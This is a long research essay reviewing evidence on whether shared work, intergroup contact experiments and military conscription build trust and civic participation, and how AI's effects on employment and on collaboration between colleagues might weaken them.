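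If interdependence produces the goodwill, AI could reduce it without eliminating any jobs. Suppose the plant installed a robotic arm that picked up whatever a slow worker missed. The same men would stand at the same belt, but a Hindu worker would no longer need to find out how hard his Muslim neighbour worked. The same applies to national service, where recruits who share a dormitory but spend the day on separate tasks would have the weaker kind of contact.

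### What people lose when they lose a job

If shared work builds trust and civic habits, losing a job should damage them. This is hard to test because a redundant worker loses things such as wages, colleagues, routine and often pride all at once, and only some of these losses involve contact with other people.

The classic study of the problem comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed during the Depression, leaving most families without work. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel went there in the early 1930s and found that people did less with their free time once they had more of it. Loans from the workers' library fell by about half, even though it had stopped charging for them. Political organisations lost members, and residents let the park become overgrown. Jahoda later argued that a job provides five things besides pay. *Bowling alone or bowling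 at all?* (Kunze and Suppa, 2017) lists them as a structure to the day, social contact, a sense of shared purpose, status and regular activity.

The library figures suggest that poverty was not the whole explanation, since the books were free. But Jahoda and her colleagues had no similar village with a working factory for comparison. Marienthal also lost its main employer during a national slump, so its experience may differ from that of a person who loses a job in a prosperous city, where the neighbours still go to work.

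*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) quotes a Marienthal woman who longed to return to the factory and said "it's not only for the money". The researchers tested whether work has value beyond the pay with 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh, where they cannot legally do formal work and only 11% of the sample had worked in the previous month. One group, chosen at random, got a part-time job for two months. A second group got the same money for answering a weekly survey, and a third got only a small fee for the survey.

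The job raised an index of psychological wellbeing, based on standardised measures such as depression, stress and self-worth, by 0.21 units. The money alone raised it by 0.06 units, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. After eight weeks, 69% of the workers were willing to work another week without pay.

Hussam and colleagues' study separates work from income more cleanly than any of the others, but it offers little support for the idea that contact is what matters. Workers walked around their own part of the camp four times a day and recorded what their neighbours were doing. The job involved some socialising but little dependence on colleagues, and the researchers found little sign that its social side explained the benefit. The clearest change was that workers felt more valuable to their families. The researchers did not vary these features of the job at random, so other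 explanations remain possible, and their index did not measure trust in strangers.

*The redundancy trauma* (Laurence, 2015) followed British adults from age 33 in 1991 to age 50 in 2008. The survey asked about trust before and after any redundancy, and recorded why each job ended. People who had lost a job through redundancy were 5% less likely to trust others at 50, after adjustment for education, social class and type of work. Among those whose work was central to their identity, the figure was nearly 9%. If these are percentage points, the average effect is about 0.1 SD.

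Pacific Standard's *Another Casualty of the Great Recession* gives slightly lower figures from the same research, 4.5% and 7%, and adds that redundancy had no effect on people without an emotional attachment to work. It also reports that the share giving the trusting answer had dropped from 69% to 54% by the age of 50. Even if everyone in the study had been made redundant, an effect of 5 points would account for only a third of that 15-point drop.

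People who lost a job between the ages of 33 and 41, and never again, were as distrustful at 50 as those who had lost one more recently, even after Laurence controlled for whether they had been in work in the meantime. Many of them would have had new wages and colleagues by then, so a continuing lack of either is an unlikely explanation. A feeling of betrayal fits better, especially as the effect was largest among people who had invested the most of themselves in their work.

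*How persistent is generalised trust*, which uses another large British panel survey, found that changes in adults' trust are temporary and that people tend to return to their long-term level. It looked at changes in trust in general, so redundancy could still have a lasting effect on a minority. But the study is a reason to treat Laurence's finding of lasting damage as a single result that needs repeating.

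*Job Displacement and Social Participation* (Brand and Burgard, 2008) used a study that followed people for more than 45 years after they left Wisconsin high schools in 1957. Workers who lost a job involuntarily between the ages of 35 and 53 were less likely to take part in community life afterwards, both at 53 and at 64. The University of Michigan's account of the research, *Burgard and Brand's work finds social toll for job layoffs*, reports that among the 4,373 people studied, a single job loss was associated with a 35% lower likelihood of involvement. Involvement fell most in youth and community groups, followed by churches and charities.

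Two details matter for oversight. Membership of political groups showed no statistically significant decline, and Brand suggested that losing a job may have convinced some people of the need for political action. People who lost jobs between 53 and 64 did not withdraw. Brand thinks older workers feel less shame because friends their age are retiring and they can call themselves retired too.

Brand and Burgard also found that falling income and worsening mental health explained very little of the withdrawal. This weakens the view that people leave clubs because they can't afford the subscription, but it doesn't establish that they leave because they miss their colleagues. Brand thinks laid-off workers stop giving back because they feel society has broken its side of a bargain.

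German evidence points more towards money. Kunze and Suppa used annual survey data from 1991 to 2011 to compare the social lives of people aged 21 to 64 before and after each became unemployed. They looked separately at people who lost jobs because a whole plant closed, since how sociable an employee is would not cause a closure. The newly unemployed went less often to concerts, theatres, cinemas and sports events, but they saw friends and relatives more often and helped them more. Volunteering and playing sport did not change.

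The changes were fairly large, about 80% as large as the change in social life that follows the birth of a child. The extra socialising faded after a few years, but the drop in public outings lasted. A later paper, *Who is bowling alone?* (2020), found that this drop was concentrated among people who already went out little.

Kunze and Suppa interpret this as a retreat into private life, in which people keep their close friends but lose the ties to acquaintances that Estlund cares about. But a shortage of cash would produce much the same pattern, because theatre tickets cost money and helping a neighbour move house does not. They left current income out of their main estimates because losing a job lowers income, so controlling for it would hide part of the effect they wanted to measure. Controlling for earlier household income and leisure time made little difference. They also found evidence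 that poor job prospects and local attitudes to unemployment contributed.

Together, these studies show fairly well that work gives people something beyond pay, and that losing it can make them withdraw. None of them isolates the loss of colleagues, and betrayal, shame or a lost sense of usefulness could explain the results at least as well as lost contact. To isolate it, a study would have to follow people who kept their salary and status but stopped working with others, such as staff whose employer moved them at random from a team to solitary work.

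### What AI has done to jobs by late 2026

AI has not emptied workplaces, and its clearest effects so far are on young people trying to enter them. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young…* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, Stanford, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

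Findings from other countries qualify this. The Banque de France reported in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026). Youth hiring had also dropped in jobs that AI barely affects, which suggests that a weak labour market explains at least some of the decline.

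The job-loss studies are a poor guide to what happens when young people are never hired. Laurence, and Brand and Burgard, found harm among people who lost established jobs in mid-career. A 23-year-old whom nobody hires has no employer to feel betrayed by, but she does miss out on having colleagues, at an age when Americans are already much less trusting than their elders. How much that matters depends partly on when people form their trust in others. If *How persistent is generalised trust* is right that people's level of trust is mostly set before adulthood, missing out on a first job may do little lasting damage to it.

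It is also unclear whether she would have less cross-cutting contact. Suppose she hoped to be a junior programmer but takes a job in a restaurant kitchen. At the software company, her coworkers might have been graduates of similar universities. In the kitchen she may work with migrants, students and people twice her age, and on a busy night she will depend on them far more continuously than programmers depend on one another. If she finds no job at all, she has neither group of coworkers. Employment figures alone cannot distinguish these cases.

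### What AI does to dealings between colleagues

People who keep their jobs may still need one another less. In *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (2024), Hoffmann and colleagues studied programmers on open-source projects, where volunteers and company staff build software in public. GitHub gave developers of the most prominent projects free access to Copilot, its AI coding assistant, so the researchers could compare people just above and just below the cut-off. Those with access spent more of their effort writing code and less managing projects, partly because they did more work alone and less with others.

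Some Anthropic employees describe something similar in *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), for which the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53. Some said they now asked Claude, the company's chatbot, questions they used to ask colleagues. Several were glad not to have to interrupt people, while others missed the conversations, and some senior staff noticed that junior ones came to them less often. Others said they collaborated as much as before. Employees of an AI company use these tools unusually heavily, so their experience may predict changes in other offices, or it may be peculiar to them.

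When a junior employee asks a colleague for help, the employee finds out who is patient and who knows the billing system, and the colleague is owed a favour. Asking can be awkward, and a chatbot may give a better answer. Estlund's argument relies on thousands of these exchanges between colleagues who would not have chosen each other.

Experiments show why employers might let these exchanges disappear. For *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) ran product-development workshops with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, a consumer-goods company, and randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one researcher and one commercial employee. Individuals with AI produced proposals as good as those of pairs without it. AI also made up for the missing specialist. Without it, researchers tended to suggest technical ideas and commercial staff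 commercial ones, but with it both groups suggested a balance of the two.

The pair was useful to the company because each member knew things the other did not. If AI supplies that knowledge, a manager has less reason to put the two together. Employees may not resist this change, because people in the same experiment who worked with AI reported more enthusiasm and less anxiety than those who worked without it. But managers also have a reason to keep teams, since pairs with AI were the most likely to produce ideas ranked in the top tenth.

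People can also be more businesslike when they work with AI. In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), Harang Ju and Sinan Aral randomly assigned more than 2,000 people to make advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. People paired with AI got more done and sent roughly a quarter fewer social messages, such as greetings and attempts to build rapport. The participants were strangers working online on a short task, so the experiment is weak evidence about colleagues who have shared an office for years.

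All of these studies used AI tools from 2025 or earlier, which were much weaker than those of late 2026. Newer systems can finish whole tasks unaided and might replace more of the help that colleagues give each other. They might also give people more time for the parts of their jobs that involve other people. For example, a nurse who no longer writes up notes could spend that time with patients and other nurses.

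No published study appears to have measured AI's effect on cross-cutting contact. The employment studies count jobs, and the studies of AI inside jobs count messages, tasks or output. Neither records whether the colleagues involved differ in class, ethnicity, religion or politics. Estlund thinks it is too soon, and perhaps impossible, to measure remote work's effect on such contact.

A reasonable first study would be possible for AI, however. A large employer could introduce an AI assistant in some offices before others, in random order, and record who asks whom for help before and after. Researchers could then see whether people first stop consulting the colleagues least like themselves, or whether the lost conversations are mostly with people they would have socialized with anyway.

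## Does contact between groups make people trust strangers?

Hindu workers in the West Bengal factory came to think better of Muslims after four months of depending on them, but most of Ghosh's questions were about Muslims as colleagues. Collective oversight also needs goodwill between strangers, because the people who sign a petition or pack a council meeting mostly don't know one another. Researchers have run dozens of experiments on whether meeting some members of a group changes how people treat the rest of it, and on average it helps a little. Few of these experiments test whether it also makes people more trusting in general.

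### Allport's hypothesis

In *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), the American psychologist Gordon Allport proposed that contact between members of different groups can reduce prejudice. Allport drew on early studies suggesting that desegregated housing and workplaces had made white Americans less prejudiced against black Americans, but did not expect all contact to help. A white family that met black people only as servants might simply have its belief in the racial hierarchy confirmed. Thomas Pettigrew, a student of Allport's, later listed four conditions for contact to work:

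- **Equal status:** the two groups have the same standing within the situation, whatever their standing outside it.
- **Common goals:** both groups want the same result.
- **Cooperation:** they have to work together to get it.
- **Support from authorities, law or custom:** people in charge want the groups to mix.

National service could meet all four conditions. Recruits of the same rank might build a flood wall together, under supervisors who expect them to get along.

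Pettigrew also suggested how contact might change minds. People may discover that their beliefs about the other group are wrong, make friends with its members, or start to question their own group's customs. They may also adjust their attitudes to fit their behavior, since it is uncomfortable to despise someone you help every day.

### How the estimate shrank

In 2006 Pettigrew and Linda Tropp published a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one average. It covered 515 studies of more than 250,000 people in 38 countries, and found that contact was associated with a 0.43 SD reduction in prejudice. An effect that large would move the share of people answering yes to a yes-or-no question from 50% to just over 70%. The improvement seemed to extend from the people met to their whole group, and even to other groups not involved in the contact. Allport's conditions appeared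 helpful but not necessary. Pettigrew and Tropp saw "little need to demonstrate further contact's general ability to lessen prejudice".

However, Paluck, Green and Green (2019) report in *The contact hypothesis re-evaluated* that only 5% of the 515 studies were experiments. Surveys made up 71%, and 24% compared groups that researchers had not formed at random. Like Mutz and Mondak's workplace surveys, most of these studies could not show whether the contact or the tolerance came first.

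Paluck, Green and Green found 27 studies that assigned contact at random and measured its effects at least a day after it began. The average effect hardly changed, at 0.39 SD, but the less precise experiments tended to report larger effects, which suggests the average may be too high. Chance can push a small experiment's result far above or below the true effect. If researchers published every result, they would scatter evenly around the true effect, but if disappointing results go unpublished, the remaining small experiments will overstate it. Researchers can also inflate the effect by measuring ten attitudes and writing mainly about the two that improved.

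Three of the 27 experiments had a pre-analysis plan, a public document that commits researchers to their methods before they see the results. Their average effect was 0.016 SD, or less than one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. Three experiments are too few for a reliable average, but the gap between 0.016 and 0.39 suggested that much of the larger figure came from selective reporting.

*Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe, 2025) reduced this problem by starting from public registries, where researchers describe an experiment before analysing it. Lowe searched three registries up to the end of 2023, found 53 experiments on contact that met the criteria, and obtained results for 41, with 39,623 participants in 23 countries. The average includes only outcomes that the researchers had named in advance as primary. Of the 12 experiments without results, five had stopped for practical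 reasons, such as trouble recruiting, and two had not finished collecting data, so it is unlikely that many found no effect and went unreported.

Lowe separates two comparisons. The first measures the effect of contact alone by comparing people in mixed groups with people who did the same activity in unmixed or less mixed groups. The average effect is 0.08 standard deviations (SD), or about 4 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. The second compares people who joined a mixed programme with people who didn't join any programme, so it also includes the effects of any training, sport or lectures that came with the contact. The average effect there is 0.13 SD.

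An experiment in northern Nigeria shows that the apparent effect of contact depends on the comparison group. Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren gave Christian and Muslim men 16 weeks of computer training, in mixed or single-religion classes. Men in mixed classes discriminated less against the other religion than men in single-religion classes. Compared with taking no class, however, the mixed classes had not reduced prejudice, and the single-religion classes had made men favour their own group more. Lowe found no general pattern of harm from unmixed groups in the five experiments that could test for it. Still, a service programme that let recruits serve only among people like themselves would risk strengthening that favouritism.

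The average effect is smaller in experiments that more closely resemble national service. The table gives Lowe's estimates in standard deviations (SD), and each row keeps the restrictions of the rows above it.

| Experiments and outcomes included | Contact alone | Whole programme |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Only outcomes about the other group in general | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Only contact in person that met all four of Allport's conditions | 0.07 | 0.06 |
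| Only contact lasting at least four hours | 0.05 | 0.02 |

No estimate in the bottom two rows is statistically distinguishable from zero. The 0.02 in the last row comes from only six experiments, but the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is 0.09 SD, so a large average effect from long, well-designed programmes is unlikely.

### How Lowe pools the results

An experiment that asked twenty questions should not count twenty times as much as one that asked a single question, so Lowe first averages the outcomes within each experiment. The averages then go into a two-line model that the statistician Donald Rubin published in 1981:

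τ̂ₖ ~ N(τₖ, seₖ²)

τₖ ~ N(τ, σ²)

In the first line, the measured effect in experiment *k*, τ̂ₖ, differs from the true effect in that place, τₖ, because chance decides which people end up in which group. N is the normal distribution, or bell curve, and seₖ is the standard error, the typical size of this difference. In the second line, the true effects vary from place to place around an overall average τ, with a standard deviation of σ.

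Estimating both lines together separates real differences from noise. Suppose the overall average is 0.08 SD and σ is 0.1, and an experiment with a standard error of 0.1 measures an effect of 0.30. Chance and local conditions are equally plausible reasons for the high result, so the best guess at the true effect is halfway between 0.08 and 0.30, or 0.19. If a bigger experiment with a smaller standard error had also measured 0.30, the best guess would be closer to 0.30.

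Lowe estimates that the true effect varies between places with a standard deviation (σ) of roughly 0.1 SD, which is larger than the average effect. This variation matters more than the average to someone planning a programme. For contact alone, the true effect in a new place should fall between about −0.2 and 0.35 SD 95% of the time (the 95% prediction interval). If half the recruits would otherwise say they were happy to have a neighbour from the other group, the programme might leave that share between 40% and about 67%. About three-quarters of new programmes should have a positive effect, and the rest would do harm, usually slight. Meeting all of Allport's conditions does not remove that risk.

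A planner could not rely on a small pilot to tell which kind of programme she had. By the usual formula, an evaluation needs about 2,450 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.08 standard deviations, though good data on people's earlier attitudes would reduce that number. None of Lowe's 41 experiments had as many as 4,900 participants. If a pilot with 200 recruits reported a large success, the result would probably be due to chance.

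### Why a newer estimate is larger

Clochard (2026), in *Reducing Prejudice*, pooled 209 outcomes from 61 papers and found an average effect of 0.29 SD, more than three times Lowe's figure for contact alone. Most of the gap comes from which results Clochard and Lowe counted. Clochard included unregistered experiments, some from the 1970s, and used all the main outcomes in each paper, whether or not the researchers had named them in advance. The average also mixes contact alone with whole programmes. When Clochard kept only registered experiments, the average fell to 0.15 SD, close to Lowe's 0.13 for whole programmes.

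The choice of outcomes changes the result even within the same experiments. When Lowe applied the stricter rule about primary outcomes to 13 experiments that were also in an earlier version of Clochard's analysis, their average effect fell from 0.12 to 0.04 SD. Clochard left out online contact, but this cannot explain the higher figure, since the online experiments in Lowe's collection found larger effects than the in-person ones.

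Clochard also found that the published results cluster just above the threshold for statistical significance, as they would if researchers had adjusted their analyses until the results crossed it. Two methods of correcting for selective reporting give average effects of 0.24 and 0.17 SD. These corrections rely on assumptions about how results came to be missing or adjusted, whereas Lowe's approach avoids most of the problem. Lowe's estimates are therefore the better guide for a new programme, though both analyses find a positive average effect.

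### Football in Iraq

The averages combine attitudes to people someone has met with attitudes to people they have not. Two sports experiments measured both.

When the Islamic State captured Mosul in June 2014, its offensive drove about 100,000 Christians into Iraqi Kurdistan. Many believed that their Muslim neighbours had helped the attackers. Mousa (2020), in *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, recruited 42 amateur Christian football teams in two northern cities for two-month leagues. Every team had to accept three extra players. Mousa ranked the teams by how much their members felt they had in common with Sunni Arabs, paired teams with similar scores, and randomly assigned Muslim newcomers to one team in each pair and Christian newcomers to the other. The newcomers were equally skilled, and league rules gave them similar playing time.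 The Islamic State had displaced all the Muslim players too, so no Christian would be playing beside a possible collaborator.

Within football, the Christians with Muslim teammates were 13 percentage points more likely to accept a place in a mixed team next season, and 26 points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to win a sportsmanship prize. Six months after the leagues ended, they were 49 points more likely to train with Muslims every week. Some of that was because old teammates kept playing together, but 15% of the mixed teams had also recruited Muslims from other teams or the neighbourhood.

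Mousa then measured behaviour away from the pitch. Every player got an invitation to a dinner and dance with Muslim players and their families, and an $8 voucher for a restaurant in Mosul, a mostly Muslim city a 40-minute drive away. The players could also give the dollar they earned for a survey either to a Christian organisation, such as their church, or to a charity serving both religions. Mousa detected no effect on any of these choices. Christians from mixed teams also didn't feel more comfortable with Muslim neighbours, or blame Muslim civilians less for what Christians had suffered.

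Some of this contrast may come from how much each test demanded. Voting for a fair-minded opponent was easy, while going to dinner in Mosul took fuel and time and may have been frightening. But Mousa also asked the players whether they would trust a Muslim to receive a cash transfer on their behalf. That question was the closest the experiment came to measuring trust in strangers, and although it was also easy to answer, the players' trust did not improve.

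Some results suggested wider change. Christians from mixed teams agreed more strongly, by 0.43 standard deviations, with statements about national unity, such as that dividing Iraq into religious and ethnic groups is arbitrary. Players on mixed teams that reached the final also behaved more tolerantly towards Muslim strangers, so the effects of an unusually good experience might extend beyond teammates. Mousa had not predicted this last result but found it while exploring the data, and only a few teams can reach a final.

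### Cricket in India

Lowe's own experiment, *Types of Contact* (2021), involved 1,261 people in India, with an average age of 18. It randomly assigned them to a single-caste cricket team, a mixed-caste team or no team. It also matched teams at random, so players met men from other castes as teammates, opponents or both.

Men whose teammates all came from other castes chose about 50% more other-caste players for a future match. They also traded with and befriended men from other castes who had not been on their team, but these effects were weaker and reached only people in the village's existing social network. The average effect of mixing across all primary outcomes was 0.20 SD. For outcomes about other castes in general, it was 0.05 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero.

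Players also took part in a trust game, in which one person decides how much money to send to a partner, who receives a larger sum and decides how much to return. Men from single-caste teams sent more than men who had not played cricket, whatever their partner's caste. Men whose team happened to include existing friends also sent more. In this experiment, trust in other people rose after a few hours of sport with men of the same caste. This is only one result, and in Nigeria unmixed classes led men to favour their own side. Still, shared work might build generalised trust without cross-cutting contact, and such contact might reduce prejudice without having that effect.

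The cricket leagues also tested two of Allport's conditions. Playing alongside men from other castes improved relations, while playing against them may have worsened them slightly, though Lowe could not measure that effect precisely. This supports the idea that common goals help. Cooperation seemed less important, since paying players for their own performance worked about as well as paying them for the team's. In Clochard's analysis, however, contact had smaller effects in experiments that outside raters judged to have stronger common goals. The raters' average scores ran only from 43 to 86 out of 100, so the comparison cannot show what happens when groups share no goal. Lowe's finding also deserves more weight because chance decided who played with whom, whereas Clochard compares experiments that differ in many other ways.

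### Why goodwill may stop at the people met

A few experiments in Lowe's collection measured how the same contact affected both relations with the people involved and attitudes to their group as a whole. The effects on attitudes to the group were 0.14 to 0.20 standard deviations smaller, enough to cancel most or all of a typical gain. Clochard found a smaller gap and a clear average improvement in attitudes to whole groups, but included unregistered studies.

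One explanation is what psychologists call subtyping: a Christian who likes his Muslim teammate may decide that the teammate is not like other Muslims, and keep his opinion of the rest. His caution could also be reasonable, because three footballers who had themselves fled the Islamic State are poor evidence about the people of Mosul.

If meeting a few members of a group is weak evidence about the whole group, meeting more should help. Chakraborty and colleagues tested this in India, as Lowe, one of the researchers, recounts. Some Hindus kept one Muslim work partner for six days, while others had a new one each day. Keeping the same partner produced more friendships and economic ties. Only changing partners altered participants' beliefs about Muslims in general, and neither arrangement altered their behaviour towards Muslims in general. In national service, keeping recruits in one small team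 for a year might give them lasting friends, while rotating them might do more to improve their opinion of their teammates' groups.

Psychologists disagree about whether people should be aware of their group identities during contact. Some think people get on better when they meet as individuals. Others argue that a Hindu who hardly notices that his partner is Muslim will learn nothing about Muslims, so the partner should be obviously Muslim and seem typical of the group. Most recent experiments keep group identity in the background, because participants who guess the purpose of a study may give the answers they think the researchers want. As a result, there is little field evidence on which view is right.

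### When mixing does nothing or backfires

Two experiments in Hungarian schools tested something close to a policy that a government could easily copy. Felix Elwert, Tamás Keller and Andreas Kotsadam randomly assigned children to shared desks. One study looked at deskmates of another ethnicity, and the second at deskmates of the other sex. Each covered more than 2,000 pupils, aged about 12, who spent several hundred hours next to their deskmates. Sharing a desk had no detectable effect on discrimination or friendship between ethnic groups, or on beliefs about the other sex's ability. A new seating plan costs almost nothing, so even an improvement of 0.05 standard deviations would have been worthwhile.

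Lowe classes both studies as meeting Allport's conditions. But deskmates may not need each other much, since each child can finish the exercise alone. In Ghosh's factory, attitudes changed only where workers had to coordinate continuously. Interdependence cannot be the whole explanation, though, because soldiers who shared rooms in Norwegian barracks had to cooperate, and the lasting effects were still limited. An Afghan training programme brought local people and migrants together for over 300 hours, but locals' attitudes and behaviour towards migrants had not changed at least eight months later.

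Contact can also make people less willing to mix. *Intergroup Contact, Empathy Education, and Refugee-Native Integration* (Mousa, Naumann and Scacco, 2025) studied 887 young people in Lebanon, 59% of them Syrian refugees and the rest Lebanese. More than half had no friend of the other nationality, partly because Lebanese children attended school in the morning and Syrians in the afternoon. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a small support group that was either mixed or of a single nationality. The groups met for two hours a week over 12 weeks, with lessons on topics such as friendship and managing anger.

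The mixed groups followed Allport's advice closely. The children worked on joint tasks under ground rules about respect, and a charity that both communities used ran the programme, but prejudice did not fall. About a month after the programme, the charity invited the children to traditional dance performances celebrating each nationality's culture. Children from mixed groups were 5 to 10 percentage points less likely to attend the other nationality's event. The Lebanese children accounted for the whole decline.

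Mousa and colleagues found evidence consistent with several explanations, including bad experiences in the groups and a feeling among the Lebanese that their higher status was threatened. Lowe mentions another possibility, that children who had just spent 12 weeks with the other nationality wanted a break. If so, the effect might be harmless and short-lived. Politics may also have mattered, since Lebanon's army began deporting thousands of Syrians before the last groups had finished.

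Lowe, Ghosh and others found a similar result when they ran two-week camps for Hindu and Muslim boys in West Bengal. Afterwards, Hindus from teams that were half Muslim were less willing to play with a Muslim stranger than Hindus from teams that were one-fifth Muslim. But boys from both kinds of team had better relations with the other religion than boys who stayed at home, and their new friendships lasted at least a year. Lectures presenting India as a nation for all its religions seem to have contributed. A programme can therefore improve relations overall even if more mixing within it makes participants less open to strangers.

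In both countries the negative effect came from the dominant group. This matters for a national programme because most recruits in most places will belong to a majority.

Other methods may work better than mixing alone. Mousa and colleagues also taught some of the Lebanese and Syrian groups empathy skills, such as active listening and understanding other people's feelings. The lessons modestly reduced prejudice and made Lebanese children more willing to let refugees stay in the country, though combining them with mixed groups strengthened the backlash. In Florida, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla sent canvassers door to door, varying both the topic they discussed and whether the canvasser was transgender. A short talk that asked residents to consider a transgender person's point of view raised tolerance by 0.3 to 0.4 SD. Meeting a transgender canvasser added about 0.1 SD at first but had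 no clear effect after that. Later trials of such conversations found effects about half as large.

### What the experiments leave out

Lowe includes only outcomes that concern prejudice or relations between groups. The typical outcome is how warmly Hindus feel towards Muslims or locals towards refugees, rather than whether they think most people can be trusted. Suppose a programme raises trust in Muslims by 4 percentage points in a town where one stranger in five is Muslim. If trust in other groups doesn't change, trust in the average stranger rises by less than 1 point. These outcomes are even further removed from civic action. An experiment can show that a recruit would welcome a refugee as a neighbour without showing whether either of them would attend a council meeting about new welfare software.

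Most of the contact was also brief. The median intervention in Lowe's collection lasted one hour, and in half of the interventions each participant met only one member of the other group. Longer contact did not produce larger effects, but there were few long experiments, and they differed from the short ones in other ways. Almost none of this evidence covers a year of full-time service.

Researchers usually measure only the participants, so they would miss any change in the wider community. In Nigeria, Christopher Grady and colleagues randomly chose ten communities with conflicts between farmers and herders for an 18-month programme, and compared them with five others. Committees of farmers and herders decided how to spend $27,000 on projects such as boreholes. Attitudes improved and people felt safer, even though most residents had taken no direct part. The size of that effect is very uncertain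 because the study covered only 15 communities. In Lebanon, Mousa and colleagues surveyed the children's parents and found no change.

None of Lowe's 41 experiments concerns race relations in the United States, although American segregation inspired the hypothesis. Older experiments do, but many of them studied university students, and Paluck, Green and Green found none that tested contact between races among people over 25. The missing age group matters less for national service, because its recruits are mostly younger. It matters more that most of the older American experiments were done before researchers began registering their plans, since effects found in such studies have tended to shrink on closer inspection.

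## What does military conscription do to trust and citizenship?

Conscription takes young men away from home for months and puts them in barracks with people they did not choose, so it offers better evidence of what compulsory national service might do than those short experiments do.

Supporters of conscription have long hoped that it would produce better citizens as well as soldiers. When Emmanuel Macron proposed a new universal service for France in 2017, he argued that it would foster "republican cohesion". According to *An undergraduate school for the nation*, many Israelis believe that military service taught them to accept people from other groups, although research has found limited effects at best.

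*Military Culture and Institutional Trust*, by Bove, Di Leo and Giani, sets out two opposite predictions about conscription. The first, more hopeful one is that officers teach recruits loyalty to the state, and recruits from different backgrounds learn to see themselves as one community. The second is that the army cuts recruits off from the rest of society and teaches them to identify with the army itself, so they may come to look down on parliaments and politicians, who limit what the army can do.

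Comparing veterans with civilians cannot show how service affects trust, because volunteers choose to join and the forces discharge some of them early. American men who have served in the armed forces give more trusting answers in the General Social Survey than men who have not, but the gap disappears after adjusting for differences such as age, race and education. Among men who came of age after the US draft ended in 1973, surveys since 2010 find that those who served for less than two years or more than four are less trusting than otherwise similar civilians. Draft lotteries and the dates when conscription ended allow fairer comparisons.

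### Men who just missed the draft

Bove and colleagues studied 15 European countries that abolished conscription between 1961 and 2012. In each country, men born before a certain year had to serve and men born slightly later did not. The researchers compared the two groups using European Social Survey data from 2002 to 2018. The survey asked people to rate their trust in the legal system, parliament, political parties and politicians from 0 to 10. The researchers left out career soldiers, and also university graduates, who could often postpone their service.

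Men who just escaped the draft trusted these institutions more. Bove and colleagues combined the four answers into an index from 0 to 1, and the difference was 0.026, or about a quarter of a point on the original scale. They also describe it as about seven percentage points, which does not match their own estimate. Answers to such questions typically have a standard deviation of a little over 2 points, so the effect is probably a little over 0.1 standard deviations.

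Women, who did not have to serve, showed no significant change in trust at the cut-off. Bove and colleagues write that the effect was significantly larger for men than for women for all four institutions, but by the usual 5% standard their figures support this only for the legal system and political parties. The estimated effect was somewhat larger in former communist countries than in Western Europe, but the uncertainty is too great to establish a difference.

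Bove and colleagues think military culture explains the result. If armies give recruits a common outlook, former conscripts should agree with one another more than other men do. Their trust scores did vary slightly less, but the difference was significant only by a lenient test. The researchers found no sign that ending the draft changed how long men stayed in education, or how well they thought the government was running the economy, schools and health care.

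Resentment is another possible explanation. Bove and colleagues found that the effect did not depend on whether the government at the time of the interview leaned the same way politically as the one that had ended the draft. This does not rule out resentment, because a man who had to serve for a year when his younger brother did not might resent politicians of every party.

The comparison also covers everyone who was liable to serve, whether or not they did. Some men avoided the draft, especially where governments phased it out slowly, and in Germany, Italy and Spain a substantial share chose civilian service instead. The effect of serving as a soldier could therefore be larger than 0.1 SD, and part of the measured effect may come from being compelled to serve, whether as a soldier or a civilian.

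### The Danish lottery

Denmark has chosen its conscripts by lottery since 1849. Every man takes a medical examination and an intelligence test soon after turning 18, and those fit to serve draw a number. The armed forces call up the men with the lowest numbers. *Does universal conscription impose a civic penalty?* (Jakobsen and Serritzlew, 2026) studied men who took part in the lottery in the first half of 2000, when the forces called up about half of them. Service lasted nine months on average, mostly in the army, though some men served in the rescue services, which dealt with floods and fires.

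Interviewers telephoned the men in 2015 and asked all questions about conscription last, so that memories of service would not affect the other answers. About a third of those sampled took part, for a total of 1,101 interviews, and the participation rate was nearly the same in both groups.

Fifteen years after the draw, there was no detectable difference between the men called up and those who were not in their trust in other people or institutions, their attachment to Denmark or their willingness to make sacrifices for society. However, the men called up were more interested in politics, by 0.17 standard deviations, and thought it less important to teach children obedience and respect for authority, by 0.18 standard deviations.

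Jakobsen and Serritzlew tested ten outcomes. After a correction for the number of tests, the effect on political interest remains significant, but the effect on child-rearing narrowly misses the threshold. In line with the child-rearing result, 61% of the men called up said society works best with significant rules to prevent disorder rather than freedom from excessive regulation, compared with 69% of the others. Conscription does not seem to have made Danish men more authoritarian.

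Of the men called up, 69.5% completed their service. Of those not called up, 21.6% volunteered and completed service. The call-up therefore raised the share who served by 47.9 percentage points. If service caused the whole 0.17 SD difference in political interest between the two groups, the effect of serving was about 0.35 SD (0.17 ÷ 0.479). Jakobsen and Serritzlew's regression, which makes the same kind of adjustment, gives a slightly higher estimate of 0.38 SD. An effect of 0.38 SD would raise the share answering yes to a yes-or-no question from 50% to 69%.

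The 0.38 figure is less certain than the 0.17 it comes from, because the calculation assumes that a low number changed men only by making them serve. One of Jakobsen and Serritzlew's explanations casts doubt on that assumption. They suggest that men became interested in politics because the political system had forced something on them. Men with low numbers were more likely to support the Liberal Alliance, which opposes compulsory service, and less likely to support the Danish People's Party, which favours it, although these differences may be due to chance. A man who was trying to avoid service could have become interested in politics even if he never served.

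The study could have missed a small effect. With about 550 men in each group, chance alone typically produces a gap of about 0.06 SD between them, and a gap has to reach roughly 0.12 SD to be statistically significant. The true effect has to be larger than that for a study to detect it reliably, and Jakobsen and Serritzlew put that threshold at 0.15 SD.

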